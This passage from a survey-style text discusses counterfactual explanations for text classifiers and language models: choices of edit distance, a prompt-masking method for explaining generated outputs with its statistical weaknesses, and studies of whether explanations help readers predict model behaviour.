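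The choice of distance measure affects which counterfactual comes first. If the original is "The film was boring.", then "The film was exciting." and "The movie was boring." each differ from it by one word, but the second is much closer in meaning. If both change the model's label, an editor that minimises the change in meaning should return "The movie was boring." More generally, such an editor favours adversarial examples, which change the model's label even though a careful reader would label them like the original.

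This would help a developer who is looking for faults, but not someone who wants to see a favourable version of the review, because the best possible score goes to an edit that leaves the review unfavourable. For that purpose, it seems better to count the changed words and require the true label to change. Readers can also check a word count easily, whereas an embedding distance is the output of another model, which may place "boring" and "exciting" close together because they occur in similar contexts.

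The number of changed words is an unreliable measure of how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" and replacing "film" with "movie" both count as one change, although the first reverses the meaning. Reordering words can count as more than one change even when the meaning stays the same.

Guidotti describes a related choice for tabular data. One applicant could make a single large change by raising their income from $12,000 to $15,000. Another could pay off other debts and buy a car, which is two changes but perhaps a smaller change overall. He calls an edit sparse if it makes few changes and proximate if the overall change is small, and suggests weighting each feature by how hard it is to change. In "The film was boring and the acting was wooden.", replacing "boring" with "magnificent" changes one word drastically, while replacing "boring" with "slow" and "wooden" with "adequate"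 makes two mild changes. Weights for words would be harder to set than weights for income or debts, because a word's importance depends on the sentence.

### When the model writes text

All these forms require the explained model to return a label. A language model that writes a story or a news article doesn't have a single prediction to change, and its answer to the same prompt can differ from run to run. Goethals and colleagues address the first problem by adding a classifier that labels the output, for instance as toxic or not. They treat the language model and the classifier as one system that takes a prompt and returns a label.

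To deal with the variation between runs, they draw several outputs and combine the labels into a score. If G is the language model, C the classifier and S the prompt, the score can be an average over N outputs:

score(S) = (1/N) · Σ C(yᵢ), with each yᵢ drawn from G(S).

For a characteristic that the user wants to avoid, a set of words E explains the behaviour if

score(S) > t and score(S without E) < t,

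where t is a threshold, and if no smaller part of E would be enough. A flip now means that the score crosses the threshold, while single outputs may still go either way.

Their first example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", which they gave to GPT-2 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero, so "horrible" explains the negative average. But many of the new stories were still negative. If the user had set a stricter requirement, such as hardly any very negative stories, the program might have returned a different explanation or none.

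The search works as follows:

1. The program scores the original prompt and stops if the score doesn't exceed the threshold.
2. It replaces one word at a time with underscores and scores each new prompt.
3. Every word that brings the score below the threshold counts as an explanation.
4. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found.

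The program stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Goethals and colleagues applied it to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, in three case studies.

| Characteristic | Prompt | Outputs per prompt | Score | Threshold | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-leaning news | headline | 10 | share of right-leaning articles | 5 in 10 | word |
| toxicity | beginning of a text | 100 | share of toxic outputs | 5 in 100 | word |
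| negative sentiment | request for a story | 10 | average negative sentiment | 0 | sentence |

Measuring toxicity took more outputs because toxic text was rare. OLMo's overall rate was 0.6%, so ten outputs would usually contain none. This makes the method compute-intensive. For a 20-word prompt, the first round alone takes 2,000 outputs, in addition to the 100 for the original prompt.

Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, Llama and OLMo each wrote right-leaning articles in eight of ten runs. Masking "RFK" lowered Llama's count to three, and masking "Trump" lowered OLMo's to zero. Masking the word "to" also lowered OLMo's count, to one. Goethals and colleagues consider words like "to" especially informative because nobody could have guessed from the prompt that they mattered.

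Some unexpected words may appear in explanations by chance, though. Suppose a prompt leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking a certain word makes no difference. Ten new outputs will still include fewer than five right-leaning articles in about 17% of cases. If a headline has ten such words, at least one will pass as an explanation about 84% of the time. Chance is less of a concern when the score falls from eight to zero than when it lands just below the threshold. Goethals and colleagues write that their explanations are correct, but the program accepts a word after one round of sampling. Scoring each candidate again with fresh outputs would remove many false explanations.

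The results for the headlines as a group are more convincing. Goethals and colleagues collected the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the prompts. They gave OLMo 100 new headlines containing many of these words, and 49.8% of the resulting articles were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When they replaced the words with synonyms, for instance "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister", the share fell to 31.4%. The words seem to matter in general, even if some individual explanations are due to chance.

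The other two follow-up tests are weaker. New prompts built from words in the toxicity explanations led to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for words from the most toxic prompts in general. With only 100 prompts in each group and large variation among prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance. For the stories, rewriting the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but rewriting randomly chosen sentences lowered it almost as much, to 0.31.

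The finished explanation combines two of the forms described above, as it is a set of words to remove, written as a conditional sentence about an average. The reader also needs the score, the threshold and the number of outputs, because whether "horrible" counts as an explanation depends on these choices. If a model leans to the right whatever the prompt, the program finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues consider this informative too, because it suggests that the cause is the model rather than the wording.

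### Whether readers can predict the model

A common test of an explanation is simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the model's output with its help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version with two phases. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's new answer. The predictor then receives an explanation of the original answer and predicts again:

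ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x_cf) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x_cf),

where x is the original input, y the model's answer, x_cf the altered input and e the explanation. The gain in accuracy from the first phase to the second measures how useful the explanation is. The first phase is necessary because anyone can guess that a sentiment classifier will label "The film was thrilling." positive.

Wu and colleagues report that Polyjuice's counterfactuals revealed model behaviour that human experts easily miss. This is a reason to show readers edits they would not have thought of themselves, but it doesn't establish whether to present those edits as whole sentences, differences or a ranking. Gilo and Markovitch surveyed people about whether the edited texts were plausible, not about what they had learned from them.

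Zhou and colleagues cite several broader studies of whether explanations help people or models perform a task better, and describe the results as mostly negative. They suspect that people often misunderstand the explanations, but the studies cannot confirm this because they measured only final performance.

Recent studies have tested other kinds of explanation. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news items without help. They then predicted the model's output using an explanation that listed the contributions of broader concepts, and rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanation was. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses the two-phase design with both people and language models as predictors, but its explanations are the model's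 own verbal accounts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares such accounts with descriptions of which parts of the input mattered.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the clearest warning that a specific counterfactual can mislead. Models that had behaved oddly or made mistakes explained what would have changed their behaviour, and five language models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict how they would behave. The predictors did no better with explanations from untrained models than with none. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse. The trained models' counterfactuals were confident and specific but often wrong. People might react differently, but an unchecked, precise statement about what would change an answer may well mislead them more than a vague one.

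Apart from Bove and colleagues' test of several explanations, none of these studies compares the forms in the table at the start of this section. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence that readers learn more from a full text than from a deletion set, or from a conditional sentence than from a ranking.

A suitable experiment would give every participant the same edits, each checked with the classifier, and vary only the form. Participants would predict the labels of new texts before and after seeing the explanations, and the researchers would record how long they took. The new texts should include equal numbers of replacements, insertions and deletions. If most were shortened reviews, participants who had seen deletion sets would have an unfair advantage, as would those who had seen full sentences if most of the texts contained new adjectives.
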